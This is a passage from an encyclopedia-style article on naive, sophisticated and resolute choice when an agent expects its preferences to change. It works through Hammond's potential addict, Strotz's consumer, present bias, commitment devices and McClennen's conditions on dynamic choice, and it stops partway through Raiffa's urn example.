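# Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice when an agent expects its preferences to change

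## A plan that the later self will not want to carry out

Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice are three ways an agent can act when it makes a plan but expects to prefer something else when the time comes to carry it out. The naive agent ignores the coming change, the sophisticated agent plans around it, and the resolute agent carries out the original plan despite it. Economists and philosophers study all three as part of the theory of dynamic choice, which deals with decisions made in sequence. The difficulty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), is that each choice in a series can seem perfectly well suited to the agent's concerns while the series as a whole serves them badly.

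### The potential addict

The usual tool for studying such a series is a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events in the order they occur. The agent chooses at each choice node, a chance event occurs at each chance node, and the last branches end in outcomes. A plan specifies what the agent will choose at every choice node it may reach. If the tree has only choice nodes, a plan is a single path from the start to one outcome, but if it also has chance nodes, the plan has to cover the possible results of each chance event ("if the test is positive, operate; if not, wait").

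The economist Peter Hammond gave the standard small example in 1976, and Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* presents it as a tree with two choice nodes. A person is considering whether to start taking an addictive drug. At the first node, n0, he either abstains (outcome c) or takes the drug and moves to the second node, n1. There he either stops while it is still harmless (outcome a) or carries on and becomes an addict, with serious damage to his health (outcome b).

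At n0 he ranks a first, c second and b last. He would like the drug without the consequences, but he would rather go without it than become an addict. By n1 abstaining is no longer an option, and the drug has changed his preferences so that he now ranks b above a. He can foresee all of this at n0.

A naive agent chooses at each node the plan that looks best from there, as if his later choices will follow it. At n0 the best plan is a, so he takes the drug and intends to stop. At n1 he looks again, finds that b is now best, and carries on. He ends with b, the outcome that he ranked last when he set out and that he could have avoided by doing nothing at all. (Many authors call this kind of choice "myopic".)

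A sophisticated agent starts from the end of the tree, a procedure known as backward induction. He first works out that he would choose b at n1. He would therefore not carry out plan a, so he discards it, even though the tree has a branch for it. Of the two remaining plans, b and c, he prefers c, so he never takes the drug.

A resolute agent adopts plan a at n0, takes the drug, and reaches n1 with the same craving as the naive agent. He too now prefers b, but he stops anyway because he acts on the ranking he made at n0, and he ends with a.

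| Kind of choice | Move at n0 | Move at n1 | Outcome | Place in the first ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Takes the drug, intending to stop | Carries on | b | Last |
| Sophisticated | Abstains | Never gets there | c | Second |
| Resolute | Takes the drug, intending to stop | Stops | a | First |

The resolute agent does best by the first ranking, but only if he is able to stop. Hammond's potential addict is certain that he will become an addict if he starts, and someone who takes that certainty at face value will say that c was the best outcome he could have had. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) describes psychological feasibility as the fundamental problem with resolute choice. The naive and the resolute agent do the same thing with the same intention at n0, so their conduct does not distinguish them until n1. A person who wrongly believes himself resolute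 therefore takes the naive agent's path and ends with b, while the sophisticated agent gets c.

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) compared a consumer who makes a spending plan and later disobeys it with one who chooses only among the plans he will actually follow. Hammond extended the analysis beyond consumption in 1976 and called the second consumer's strategy "sophisticated". The philosopher Edward McClennen developed resolute choice as a full alternative in 1990.

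### What counts as dynamic inconsistency

An agent is dynamically inconsistent if, without new information or error, it departs from a plan it adopted. Of the three agents, only the naive one does this. The preferences of all three reverse in the same way, so the inconsistency lies in what an agent does about the reversal. The definition specifies a plan the agent adopted because any series of moves matches some plan. Taking the drug and carrying on, for example, is the plan that leads to b. Lotito points out that Hammond used a weaker notion of consistency in later work, on which an agent counts as consistent however it moves through the tree. The naive agent is inconsistent only by comparison with a, the plan it had chosen.

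Dropping a plan because of new information is different from dropping it because preferences have changed. Suppose that at n1 the person reads a reliable trial which found long-term use of the drug to be harmless, and he carries on for that reason. He has dropped his plan, but he would have planned to carry on from the start if he had known about the trial. This suggests testing whether the earlier self's ranking would change if he knew everything the later self knows. In Hammond's example it would not, since the person at n0 already knows what awaits him at n1 and still ranks a above b. Strotz built the same condition into his question by asking whether a consumer will obey his plan even when his expectations about future desires and means all come true. The test is harder to apply when the later self insists that the experience taught him something no forecast could have conveyed.

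Errors are not changes of preference either. A person who misreads the label, takes too much and misses the moment for stopping has departed from his plan without ever preferring to. Weakness of will is more like a change of preference, and an onlooker may be unable to tell the two apart. The weak-willed user still judges at n1 that stopping would be better, but carries on. In *Rational Self-Commitment*, Verbeek (2007) distinguishes this case from a foreseen change of preference, because the standard account treats weakness of will as a lapse in rationality. On the orthodox theory of rational choice, an agent whose preference has really changed acts rationally at n1 when he follows his strongest preference at that moment, which is why the reversal is a puzzle for the theory.

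Finally, some plans contain their own exceptions. If the plan at n0 was "stop after a month, unless a doctor prescribes the drug", and a doctor does prescribe it, then the person who keeps taking it is following his plan. Resolute choice allows any number of such conditions and does not require an agent to ignore evidence. Verbeek, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, holds that plans resist reconsideration without new information, and that new information can be a ground for reopening them. But the agent has to include the exception in the plan from the start. If he adds it at n1 because he now wants b, he is still abandoning his plan.

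### Resolve and binding

The best-known example in this literature comes from the Odyssey. The goddess Circe warns Ulysses of the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. Ulysses wants to hear the song and survive, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs to be released. Strotz used lines from this passage as the epigraph to his paper.

Ulysses uses binding, or precommitment, which means removing a later option so that keeping the plan needs no resolve. Verbeek reports the social theorist Jon Elster's definition, on which an agent commits himself by acting now so that his later options are only some of those he would otherwise have had. In a decision tree, binding removes a branch. If the potential addict can arrange for a clinic to give him only a few doses, outcome b is no longer available at n1, and even a sophisticated agent can take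 the drug and count on reaching a.

An agent can also leave the later option open but attach a penalty to taking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a worker who wants to save for retirement but keeps putting it off. She signs up for a scheme that will deduct savings from her pay starting in a month, penalizes withdrawals, and requires a month's notice to leave. She can still back out later, but if the penalty is large enough, she will no longer want to.

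Ulysses at the mast is better described as sophisticated than as resolute. He predicted that he would go to the Sirens if he could, so he had himself tied up in advance, and he strains against the ropes when he hears them. A resolute Ulysses would stand at the helm with his hands free, hear the song, want to turn the ship, and still hold his course.

Some authors nevertheless use Ulysses as an example of resolve. Verbeek's Ulysses is an office worker whose way home passes a bar called the Sirens. He knows that his friends will call him in and that by then he will prefer to join them, so he decides beforehand to wave and walk on, and he does. Elster would advise him to take another route. Verbeek objects that this advice gives no weight to the decision itself, which seems to be what makes it rational for him to go home. Readers of this literature therefore have to check whether each Ulysses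 binds himself or relies on resolve alone.

The philosopher Scott Shapiro has argued that a genuine decision removes the other option, so once Ulysses has really decided to go home, he can no longer enter the bar. Resolve would then be a kind of binding. Verbeek replies that if this were true, deciding would be a perfect cure for weakness of will, and nobody could be at fault for breaking a genuine decision. People do break such decisions, and others blame them for it. A rope causally prevents an action, but if Verbeek is right, a decision gives the agent a reason, which the agent can fail to act on.

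The two methods also have different drawbacks. Binding uses up money or freedom, and Strotz thought that people do not use it more widely because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities and will give something up to keep their options open. Binding often needs other people too. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, the one who gave the order or the one begging them to break it. Resolve needs no restraints or helpers, but it depends entirely on the agent doing something it would rather not do at that moment. An agent that has kept its plans only when bound has given no evidence that it would keep them otherwise.

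### Why the preference reverses

Hammond's analysis covers any reversal, whatever its cause, and in practice there are several causes. Shefrin (2025) mentions two patterns that economists have in mind when they speak of changing preferences. People put a task off until tomorrow and then put it off again, and they plan which risks they will accept and then change their minds as events unfold.

People procrastinate because they are impatient. They give less weight to a reward the further away it is, and the weight rises steeply as the reward comes close. Someone prefers a large late reward to a small early one when both are far off, but the preference reverses when the small one is nearly within reach. The retirement saver is in this position each time a payment falls due. Her preference reverses simply because time passes, whereas the potential addict's reverses only if he takes the drug.

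Attitudes to risk can reverse a preference without any craving or impatience. The standard case is the Allais paradox, which the decision theorist Howard Raiffa turned into a two-stage problem in 1968. Most people choose a sure $1 million over a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But most also choose a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. As Lotito explains, this pair of choices conflicts with expected utility, the theory that an agent should rank gambles by the average utility of their outcomes, weighted by probability.

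Both problems contain the same choice node when drawn as trees. With a probability of 11%, the agent reaches a node where he chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble that pays $5 million with a probability of 10/11 and otherwise nothing. With the remaining 89% probability, he receives $1 million in the first problem and nothing in the second. At the start, he plans to take the certain $1 million in the first problem and to gamble in the second. But if he looks only at what lies ahead once he reaches the node, he will choose the same way in both problems, because the options are the same, and so he will break one of his two plans. Learning that he has reached the node does not give him new information in the relevant sense, because his plan already specified what to do if he got there.

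How much respect the later preference deserves depends partly on what caused the reversal. Few people would side with the addict's craving at n1, since the drug produced it. The saver's wish to spend is her own, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy she will soon regret acting on it. The gambler's case is less clear. Nothing has clouded his judgement, he may never regret taking the million, and it is hard to say why his later self, who can take it for certain, should be mistaken rather than his earlier self.

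## Naive and sophisticated planning compared

### Strotz's consumer

Strotz's consumer has a fixed stock to use up over a known period, faces no risk, and may revise his plan at any date. He judges a plan by adding up the satisfaction it brings at each moment, with a weight that depends on how far off that moment is. Strotz showed that under the best plan, a little extra consumption has the same weighted value at every date. But a date that is two years away today will be one year away next year, so its weight changes as time passes, and the plan that was best at the start is usually not the best one later.

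Suppose a naive agent has 120 units to last three periods, his satisfaction is the logarithm of the amount he consumes, and he gives the current period a weight of 1 and each later period a weight of 1/2. With logarithmic satisfaction, the best shares are proportional to the weights, so in period 1 he consumes 60 and plans to consume 30 in each later period. When period 2 arrives, its weight rises to 1 while that of period 3 stays at 1/2, so he divides the remaining 60 in the ratio of two to one. He consumes 40 and leaves 20, abandoning the equal split he planned even though nothing unexpected has happened.

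Strotz called a consumer who does not foresee that his preferences will change a spendthrift. He follows only the first part of each plan before switching to a new one, and completes none of them. Strotz proved that only discounting at a constant rate prevents this, because the relative weight of any two future dates then stays the same as they approach. A consumer who discounts at a constant rate gives 1957 and 1958 the same relative weight in 1956 as in 1957. Weights can also depend on the calendar date without causing inconsistency. For example, someone can value champagne more on his birthday than on other days, and do so consistently all year.

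A consumer who foresees the conflict can bind himself, and Strotz thought that people often pay to do so. Strotz himself, for example, took his salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. A consumer who cannot bind himself can turn to what Strotz called consistent planning, an older name for sophisticated choice.

Strotz also derived a rule that the consistent planner should replace his true discounting with a constant rate, equal to the rate at which his true weights are falling now. The rule makes him consistent but does not make him patient, because if his weights fall steeply over the first few days, he will apply that steep rate to his whole future. It also assumes that he can hold himself to a plan over each very short interval. Strotz noted that the theory becomes more complex if the consumer controls only what he consumes in the current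 period, and he had not finished working out that version. Later economists mostly adopted this version, treating the person at each date as a separate agent who controls only that date's choice.

### Discounting that favours the present

The weights in the example come from a model that the economists Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed in 1968 and David Laibson took up in the 1990s. The value of a stream of satisfactions, seen from now, is

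u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

where u₀ is the satisfaction of the current period, u₁ that of the next, and so on. Delta (δ) stands for ordinary impatience and applies once for every period of delay. Beta (β) is a single markdown on everything that does not happen now. If beta is 1, the formula reduces to discounting at a constant rate and preferences never reverse. If beta is below 1, the agent is present-biased.

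*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) illustrates the bias with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. Asked in February, almost everyone would choose the seven hours. With a beta of 1/2 and a delta of 1, a person in February compares a burden of 3.5 with one of 4. On 1 April, the seven hours count in full while the eight still count as 4, so he puts the work off.

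Foreseeing a reversal does not always change what an agent does. In *Sophisticated present bias*, Collins describes two agents, each with a beta and a delta of 0.95, who choose between $100 next week and $110 in two weeks and can reconsider after a week. Today both value the $100 at 90.25 and the $110 at 94.31. A week later they value the $100 at 100 and the $110 at 99.28. The naive agent expects to end up with the $110 and the sophisticated agent expects the $100, but both take the $100. The sophisticated agent foresees the reversal but has no earlier decision in which to act on that knowledge.

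### A task and a reward

O'Donoghue and Rabin therefore study a person who must do something exactly once and in each period can only do it now or wait. In their first example, he must write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that evening's film. The films get better each week, and their values to him are 3, 5, 8 and 13. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever he writes it, so it doesn't affect his choice of Saturday. Beta is 1/2 and delta is 1. Someone without present bias would write the report on the first Saturday and miss the film worth 3.

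The naive agent compares a cost of 3 now with 2.5 for next week (half of 5), and decides to write the report next week. On the second Saturday he compares 5 with 4, and on the third 8 with 6.5, and he waits both times. On the last Saturday he must write it, at a cost of 13. Each delay would have been the best option by his preferences at the time if he had kept to his new plan.

In the second example, the same films are now the reward. The person has a coupon for one film, and the films on successive Saturdays are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to him. Without present bias, he would wait for the last. The naive agent passes up the 3 and then the 5 because he expects to see the film worth 13, which he values at 6.5 until its Saturday comes. On the third Saturday he prefers 8 now to 6.5 later, so he uses the coupon.

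The sophisticated agent works backwards from the fourth Saturday. On each earlier Saturday, he compares the value of acting then with half the value of the outcome that waiting would actually lead to.

| Period | Task: cost now | Task: cost if he waits | Choice | Reward now | Reward if he waits | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | None left | Does it | 13 | None left | Takes it |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (done in period 4) | Waits | 8 | 6.5 (taken in period 4) | Takes it |
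| 2 | 5 | 6.5 (done in period 4) | Does it | 5 | 4 (taken in period 3) | Takes it |
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 (done in period 2) | Waits | 3 | 2.5 (taken in period 2) | Takes it |

The sophisticated agent writes the report on the second Saturday, at a cost of 5. He uses the coupon on the first Saturday to see the worst of the four films, worth 3. Foresight leaves him 8 better off than the naive agent with the report, but 5 worse off with the coupon.

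In this kind of problem the sophisticated agent never acts later than the naive one, because he knows that his own later conduct will make waiting worse than it looks. Acting sooner helps when the temptation is to put off an unpleasant task, but makes matters worse when the temptation is to grab a reward. O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that foresight helps if knowing about future lapses makes a lapse today look more harmful, and hurts if it makes a lapse today look less harmful. For example, a smoker who knows that he won't quit tomorrow if he puts it off has a reason to quit today, but someone who is sure that he will eventually become addicted may decide that he might as well start.

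Even a slight bias can do large damage. Suppose that beta is 0.9 and that a task costing 10 this week becomes 10% more expensive every week, with a deadline in week 26. Next week's cost always looks 1% lower than this week's to the naive agent, so he keeps waiting and incurs a cost of 108 at the deadline. The sophisticated agent does the task in week 2 at a cost of 11. If the task instead brings an immediate reward of 10 that grows at the same rate, the naive agent waits until week 25 and receives about 98, while the sophisticated agent takes 10 in the first week. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove more generally that a slight bias can severely harm only naive people when costs are immediate, and only sophisticated people when rewards are immediate.

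O'Donoghue and Rabin are cautious about taking the extremes of complete naivety and complete sophistication literally. A naive person may eventually learn that he procrastinates, although people who know that their projects always run late still tend to be optimistic about the current one. The sophisticated agent's tendency to give in early resembles a known result about the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who are certain when the game will end betray each other from the first round. A little uncertainty can restore cooperation for much of that game. O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that doubt about one's own future behavior could help in a similar way, but they point out that each self, unlike the players, acts only once and cannot build a reputation in the ordinary sense.

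Foresight can also make a person act too early. In another of their examples, a student has to write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The paper is worth 12 if he writes it on Friday and 18 on the other days, and the sport he misses is worth 3, 8 and 13 on the three days. Saturday is best on balance. But the sophisticated student knows that on Saturday he would put the paper off until Sunday, so he writes it on Friday, a day earlier than someone with no present bias would.

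Foresight can help even when rewards are immediate. Suppose that there are three films, worth 6, 11 and 21, that beta is again 1/2, and that the person has two coupons but can use only one a week. The naive agent uses one on the first film, intending to save the other for the third, but then uses it on the second, for a total of 17. The sophisticated agent knows that if he used a coupon on the first film, he would use the other on the second. He therefore skips the first film and sees the other two, for a total of 32. With only one coupon, he would have used it on the first film, for a total of 6.

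### An equilibrium among successive selves

Strotz compared the consumer to a family of brothers. The oldest controls the income of an estate for a year, then dies and leaves control to the next. He cares about all the brothers, but weighs their interests differently than his successors will. If he cannot tie up the estate in a trust, the best he can do is to choose this year's payments by taking into account how his successors will distribute the income in later years.

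In the backward steps in the table, each self likewise makes the choice that is best for him given what the later selves will in fact choose. Game theorists call this a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and it requires each choice to be best even in periods the agent never reaches. The holder of the coupon uses it in period 1 because of what he would have done in periods 2 and 3, so his strategy has to specify those choices too. The naive agent also makes the best choice given the later choices he expects, but his later selves choose differently.

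An equilibrium of this kind can leave every self worse off than another available outcome. Compare seeing the film worth 3 in period 1 with seeing the one worth 13 in period 4. The first self values them at 3 and 6.5. For the later selves, the first film would already be in the past, so each would rather have the last one still to come. All four selves therefore prefer the last film, yet they end up with the first. This happens because the third self, though he prefers the last film to having none left to see, would rather see the film worth 8 immediately, and the earlier selves know it. The result could change only if the third self were willing to wait against his own preference.

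O'Donoghue and Rabin give a more extreme case, in which the sophisticated agent picks an option that is worse in every respect than another available one. He must do something once in three periods. Acting in period 1 brings no pleasure and a later cost of 1. Acting in period 2 brings an immediate pleasure of 5 and a later cost of 8. Acting in period 3 brings a pleasure of 1 and no cost. With a beta of 1/2, the second self would act, since the immediate pleasure of 5 outweighs a later cost that counts as 4. The first self wants to prevent that, so he acts in period 1, even though acting in period 3 would bring more pleasure at no cost. An observer unaware of the temptation in period 2 would find this choice hard to explain.

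Backward induction needs a rule for ties. O'Donoghue and Rabin assume that an indifferent agent acts at once, and they remark that exact ties are rare, but the outcome can depend heavily on how a tie is broken. If the last film were worth 16 instead of 13, the third self would be indifferent between 8 now and 16 later. If he takes the 8, the earlier selves still prefer to act at once, and the agent sees the film worth 3. If he waits, the earlier selves have good reason to wait too, and the agent sees the film worth 16, which the first self strongly prefers.

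In a finite tree with a rule for ties, backward induction always yields a sophisticated plan. Where the agent can choose any amount on a continuous scale, there may be none, as the economists Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari showed in 1973. For example, an earlier self may want to leave as much as possible to a later self, who will spend any amount below 50 sensibly but squander 50 or more. Leaving 49 is better than leaving 48, and 49.9 is better still. Every amount below 50 can be improved on, so no best amount exists. If the later self is indifferent at exactly 50, he could break the tie in the earlier self's favour, which would make 50 the best amount. With three or more selves, however, breaking a tie in favour of one predecessor may disadvantage another.

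Many people probably fall between the two types, because they know that they will be present-biased but underestimate by how much. In the coupon example, a small difference in self-knowledge can change the outcome. The agent's true beta is 1/2. If he believes that his later selves will have a beta of 0.6, he predicts that on the third Saturday he will choose the film worth 8 over waiting for the one worth 13, which will then count as only 7.8, so he uses the coupon immediately, on the film worth 3. If he makes the larger mistake of believing that beta will be 0.62, he predicts that he will wait for the last film, since it will then count as 8.06. He therefore skips the first two films but, like a fully naive agent, uses the coupon on the third, which is worth 8 rather than 3.

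### Who saves more

Strotz thought of the consumer who has learned to plan consistently as thrifty, but Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024) show in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?* that in a large class of cases, present-biased people who understand their bias do not save more than those who do not. If they did so in general, teaching people about their own inconsistency would be a cheap way to raise saving. In the paper's model, a consumer spends down his wealth over any finite number of periods, with any pattern of discounting. His satisfaction from consuming c is c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), or log c when θ = 1, where theta (θ) measures how strongly he resists uneven consumption over time.

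Pollak showed in 1968 that the two types save the same share of their wealth when theta is 1. The new result is that the sophisticated consumer saves more if theta is above 1 and less if it is below 1, except in the last two periods, when their shares always coincide. How they discount the future does not affect which of them saves more, although without unusual discounting the two types would not differ. The result holds even for people biased towards the future, with a beta above 1.

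The consumer with 120 units for three periods and a beta of 1/2 shows how this works:

| Theta | Naive agent saves in period 1 | Sophisticated agent saves in period 1 | Share of the savings that the period 2 self will spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 40.0 | 37.2 | 80% |
| 1 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 67% |
| 2 | 70.3 | 70.7 | 59% |

The naive agent believes that he will divide his savings equally between periods 2 and 3. The sophisticated agent knows that his period 2 self will take more than half. This gives him a reason to spend more now, because each unit he saves will do less good than it could, and a reason to save more, because he foresees a poorer future than the naive agent does. The first reason is stronger when theta is below 1, the second is stronger when theta is above 1, and they cancel out when theta is exactly 1.

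It is unclear which of these cases is realistic. According to Groneck and colleagues, standard estimates in macroeconomics suggest a theta of about 2 or more, while some models of financial markets use values near 1/2. In their illustration with a theta of 2, the sophisticated consumer spends 0.8% less than the naive one at the start of the period they model and 1.4% more at the end. The gaps are much larger with a theta of 1/2. The result still holds if the consumer invests in risky assets, but it fails if his wages are uncertain or he cannot borrow freely. In those cases, the amount one self leaves affects the share the next self spends, so the sophisticated consumer can use his saving to influence his later selves, which the naive consumer never thinks of doing.

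When theta is 1, an observer cannot tell from spending alone whether a consumer is naive or sophisticated. Both consumers in the example spend 60, 40 and 20, and so would a person with unchanging tastes who gave the three periods weights of 3, 2 and 1. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, give two sufficient conditions for naive and sophisticated choice to lead to a common plan that fixed preferences could also explain.

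### What binding is worth

To find evidence that people foresee their own reversals, economists have therefore looked for people who choose to bind themselves. A person whose preferences stay the same gains nothing from removing his own later options. The naive agent's preferences do change, but he does not expect them to, so he sees no use for binding either. In the coupon example, he is confident in period 1 that he will wait for the film worth 13, so he would not pay someone to lock the coupon away until then. O'Donoghue and Rabin take the use of Christmas clubs, alcohol clinics and weight-loss camps as evidence that at least some people are sophisticated, though they believe most people are partly sophisticated and partly naive.

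The most an agent should pay to be bound is the value of the outcome he will get if bound minus the value of the outcome he predicts otherwise, both judged at the time of payment. For the sophisticated holder of the coupon in period 1, the film worth 13 counts as 6.5, and without binding he will settle for 3, so he should pay up to 3.5. The naive agent expects 6.5 whether or not he is bound, so he offers nothing. But without binding he will actually see the film worth 8, which counts as 4 in period 1, so locking the coupon away would be worth 2.5 to him.

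A commitment device is worth only its improvement over what the agent would do without it, which is not always the outcome he fears most. To Hammond's potential addict, a clinic that limits doses is worth the difference between harmless use and abstaining, not between harmless use and addiction, because without the clinic he would never start.

Foresight does not always create a demand for binding. On the first Saturday, the sophisticated agent expects to write the report next week, at a cost that counts as 2.5. That is already the best of his four options, so he has no reason to pay for binding. The naive agent won't pay either, because he also expects to write the report next week. But he will end up writing it at a cost of 13, which counts as 6.5, so a binding deadline in the second week would save him 4.

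The amount the sophisticated author would pay to commit himself also depends on when he gets the offer. A week before the first Saturday, all four costs lie in the future, and he would like to write the report on the first Saturday. Binding himself to that date would cut the cost from 5 to 3, and since he halves both figures, he would pay up to 1. Once the first Saturday arrives, he would pay nothing. Strotz saw the same pattern in the United States Army's practice of offering volunteers a furlough that began on the day they enlisted, which appealed to people who wanted the discipline of the army, but not immediately.

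A sophisticated agent should give up less to bind himself when the later option is uncertain. Suppose there is a 1 in 4 chance that the cinema will cancel the last film at short notice. Waiting for it is then worth about 4.9 in period 1 instead of 6.5, so he should give up at most 1.9 to lock the coupon away. He should also deduct something for unforeseen opportunities that binding would rule out.

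A penalty only works if it is larger than the temptation. On the third Saturday the agent gains 1.5 by taking 8 instead of waiting for a film that he then values at 6.5, so an immediate fine must exceed 1.5 to stop him, and he would pay up to 1.5 to anyone who could release him from the arrangement. An agent who underestimates his bias will choose too small a fine. If he believes that his later beta will be 0.6, he expects the temptation to be only 0.2 and thinks that a fine of 0.3 will be enough. On the third Saturday he watches the film anyway and pays the fine, which leaves him with 7.7. Without the fine he would have watched the first Saturday's film, worth only 3. The failed commitment still helped him because he skipped the first two films in the belief that he would wait for the last one.

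## What resolute choice is and which principle it gives up

A fine or a locked-away coupon changes what the agent will do later by changing his options. The resolute agent leaves his options as they are and follows his plan. This requires him to reject a principle that the naive and the sophisticated agent both accept. McClennen identified that principle with an example about gambling for money, in which nobody's tastes change.

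### A reversal without any change of taste

McClennen took his lotteries from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and Lotito works through the example in detail. The agent prefers $2,400 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but he also prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Each preference seems sensible on its own. If he can have $2,400 for certain, a 1 in 34 risk of getting nothing is a lot to accept for an extra $100. If he will probably get nothing anyway, one percentage point hardly matters.

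Together, the two preferences conflict with expected utility theory. If we set the utility of getting nothing to 0, the agent's first preference implies that the utility of $2,400 is more than 33/34 of the utility of $2,500, and his second implies that it is less. Economists call this pattern the common ratio effect, because multiplying both winning probabilities in the first pair of options by 0.34 gives the second pair.

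The agent has violated the independence axiom, one of the assumptions behind expected utility. If he prefers A to B, the axiom requires him to prefer a chance of A to an equal chance of B, provided that he gets the same thing, Q, whenever the chance fails. Expected utility satisfies the axiom because Q adds the same amount to both sides and cancels out. Here A is the certain $2,400, B is the gamble, Q is nothing, and the chance is 34%.

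The economist Mark Machina showed that any violation of the axiom can produce a reversal. Imagine that an agent has some probability of getting to choose between A and B, and otherwise receives Q. If he prefers A to B, but prefers a chance of B to the same chance of A, with Q otherwise, he will plan at the start to take B but will want A if he gets to choose.

McClennen's tree includes one more option, which adds a dollar to every outcome of the 34% chance of $2,400, so it pays $2,401 with a 34% chance and $1 otherwise. The agent prefers this to the version without the dollar, but the extra dollar is too little to make him prefer it to the 33% chance of $2,500.

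At the first choice node, n0, he either takes this added option or enters a lottery. The lottery gives him a 66% chance of nothing and a 34% chance of reaching a second choice node, n1, where he chooses between $2,400 for certain and the gamble. He therefore has three plans, each with its own prospect (a set of possible outcomes and their probabilities).

| Plan | Prospect | Rank at n0 |
|---|---|---|
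| Enter the lottery and gamble at n1 | $2,500 at 33%, otherwise nothing | First |
| Take the added option | $2,401 at 34%, otherwise $1 | Second |
| Enter the lottery and take the $2,400 at n1 | $2,400 at 34%, otherwise nothing | Last |

The naive agent enters the lottery intending to gamble, but if he reaches n1, he takes $2,400 for certain instead. So before the draw, he really had a 34% chance of $2,400. If the same draw had decided the added option, that option would have left him a dollar better off whether he won or lost.

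The sophisticated agent foresees that he would take the $2,400 at n1, so he discards the plan to gamble. Of the two remaining plans, he prefers the added option, so he takes it at n0. The resolute agent enters the lottery, gambles if he reaches n1, and so gets the prospect that all three agents ranked first.

### The four conditions

McClennen explains the difference between the three agents with four conditions on rational choice in a tree.

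Simple reduction applies when the agent makes a single choice at the start and leaves the rest to chance. It requires him to judge plans only by their prospects. He would violate it if he preferred a two-stage draw, because he enjoyed the suspense, to a single draw with the same chances of the same sums.

In the extensive form of a decision tree, the agent makes each choice when he comes to it. In the normal form, he picks a whole plan at the start and, say, a machine carries it out. The coincidence of normal and extensive form requires him to find the same plans acceptable in both forms. Combined with simple reduction, this condition means that he judges plans by their prospects, however many choices the tree contains.

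Dynamic consistency requires an agent to find the same options acceptable at a later node as he did when he adopted his plan. Separability requires him to choose at a node as he would if the tree began there, so his choice can't depend on options he passed up or on what might have happened on other branches.

The exact versions need some notation. Let S be the set of plans in a tree, and let D(S) be the plans that the agent judges acceptable at the start, by whatever standard he uses. If s is a plan, s(n) is the part of it that remains at node n. There are then three sets of remaining plans to compare at n:

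- D(S)(n) contains what remains at n of the plans he found acceptable at the start.
- D(S(n)) contains the remaining plans he finds acceptable when he is at n.
- D(S(n)ᵈ) contains those he would find acceptable if a new tree began at n. (The d stands for *de novo*.)

| Condition | Exact statement |
|---|---|
| Simple reduction | If every plan in S requires only one choice, made at the start, then s is in D(S) if and only if its prospect is among the acceptable prospects |
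| Coincidence of forms | s is in D(S) if and only if its normal-form version is acceptable in the normal form of the tree |
| Dynamic consistency | At every choice node n where D(S)(n) is not empty, D(S(n)) is the same set as D(S)(n) |
| Separability | At every choice node n, s(n) is in D(S(n)) if and only if its counterpart in the new tree is in D(S(n)ᵈ) |

Nobody with the preferences in McClennen's example can satisfy all four principles. Suppose someone tries. In the normal form of the tree he makes only one choice, so simple reduction requires him to pick the plan with the best prospect, which is to enter the lottery and gamble. The coincidence of forms also makes this the acceptable plan when he has to carry it out himself. Dynamic consistency then requires him to find the gamble acceptable, and the $2,400 unacceptable, when he reaches n1. Separability requires him to judge them the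 same way in a new tree that begins at n1. But that tree contains only one choice, so simple reduction applies again and he prefers the $2,400, which contradicts the earlier judgment.

Each of the three agents avoids the contradiction in a different way. The sophisticated agent denies that a plan is acceptable just because he would choose it for a machine to carry out. The naive agent accepts the plan but takes the $2,400 at n1. The resolute agent gambles at n1, although he would take the $2,400 if the tree began there.

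| Kind of choice | Simple reduction | Coincidence of forms | Dynamic consistency | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Keeps | Keeps | Gives up | Keeps |
| Sophisticated | Keeps | Gives up | Keeps | Keeps |
| Resolute | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Gives up |

The sophisticated agent still judges plans by their prospects, but only plans that he would carry out, which are those whose remaining part he would choose afresh at every later choice node. So he treats a plan differently depending on who has to carry it out. He would enter the lottery and gamble if a machine made the choice at n1, but he takes the added option if he has to make that choice himself. The machine is a form of binding, and he would pay for it.

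He may even refuse free information. Suppose the added option is not available and he has to enter the lottery. If he must choose between the gamble and the $2,400 before he learns the result of the draw, he compares whole prospects and picks his favourite, the 33% chance of $2,500. If he learns the result first, he will take the $2,400 whenever he has the choice, which gives him a 34% chance of $2,400 overall. He likes that prospect less, so he would rather not learn the result before choosing. Machina listed this aversion to free information among the drawbacks of sophisticated choice.

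Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, use a shorter list of conditions. Their "Reduction" covers both simple reduction and the coincidence of forms, and they call separability "Consequentialism". They report that most decision theorists take rationality to require sophisticated choice, so McClennen is in the minority in being willing to give up separability.

### Hammond's argument for looking only ahead

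Separability is hard to give up because it seems natural. Lotito recounts how Raiffa illustrated this with a staged version of the Allais paradox, using an urn of 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. At 8.55 a.m. the agent announces whether, if he draws a white ball, he will take a certain $1 million or a gamble for $5 million. At 9.00 he draws a white ball, and at 9.05 he chooses. Raiffa asked whether that choice should depend on the prize he would have received for an orange ball, and whether it should differ from his announcement at 8.55.

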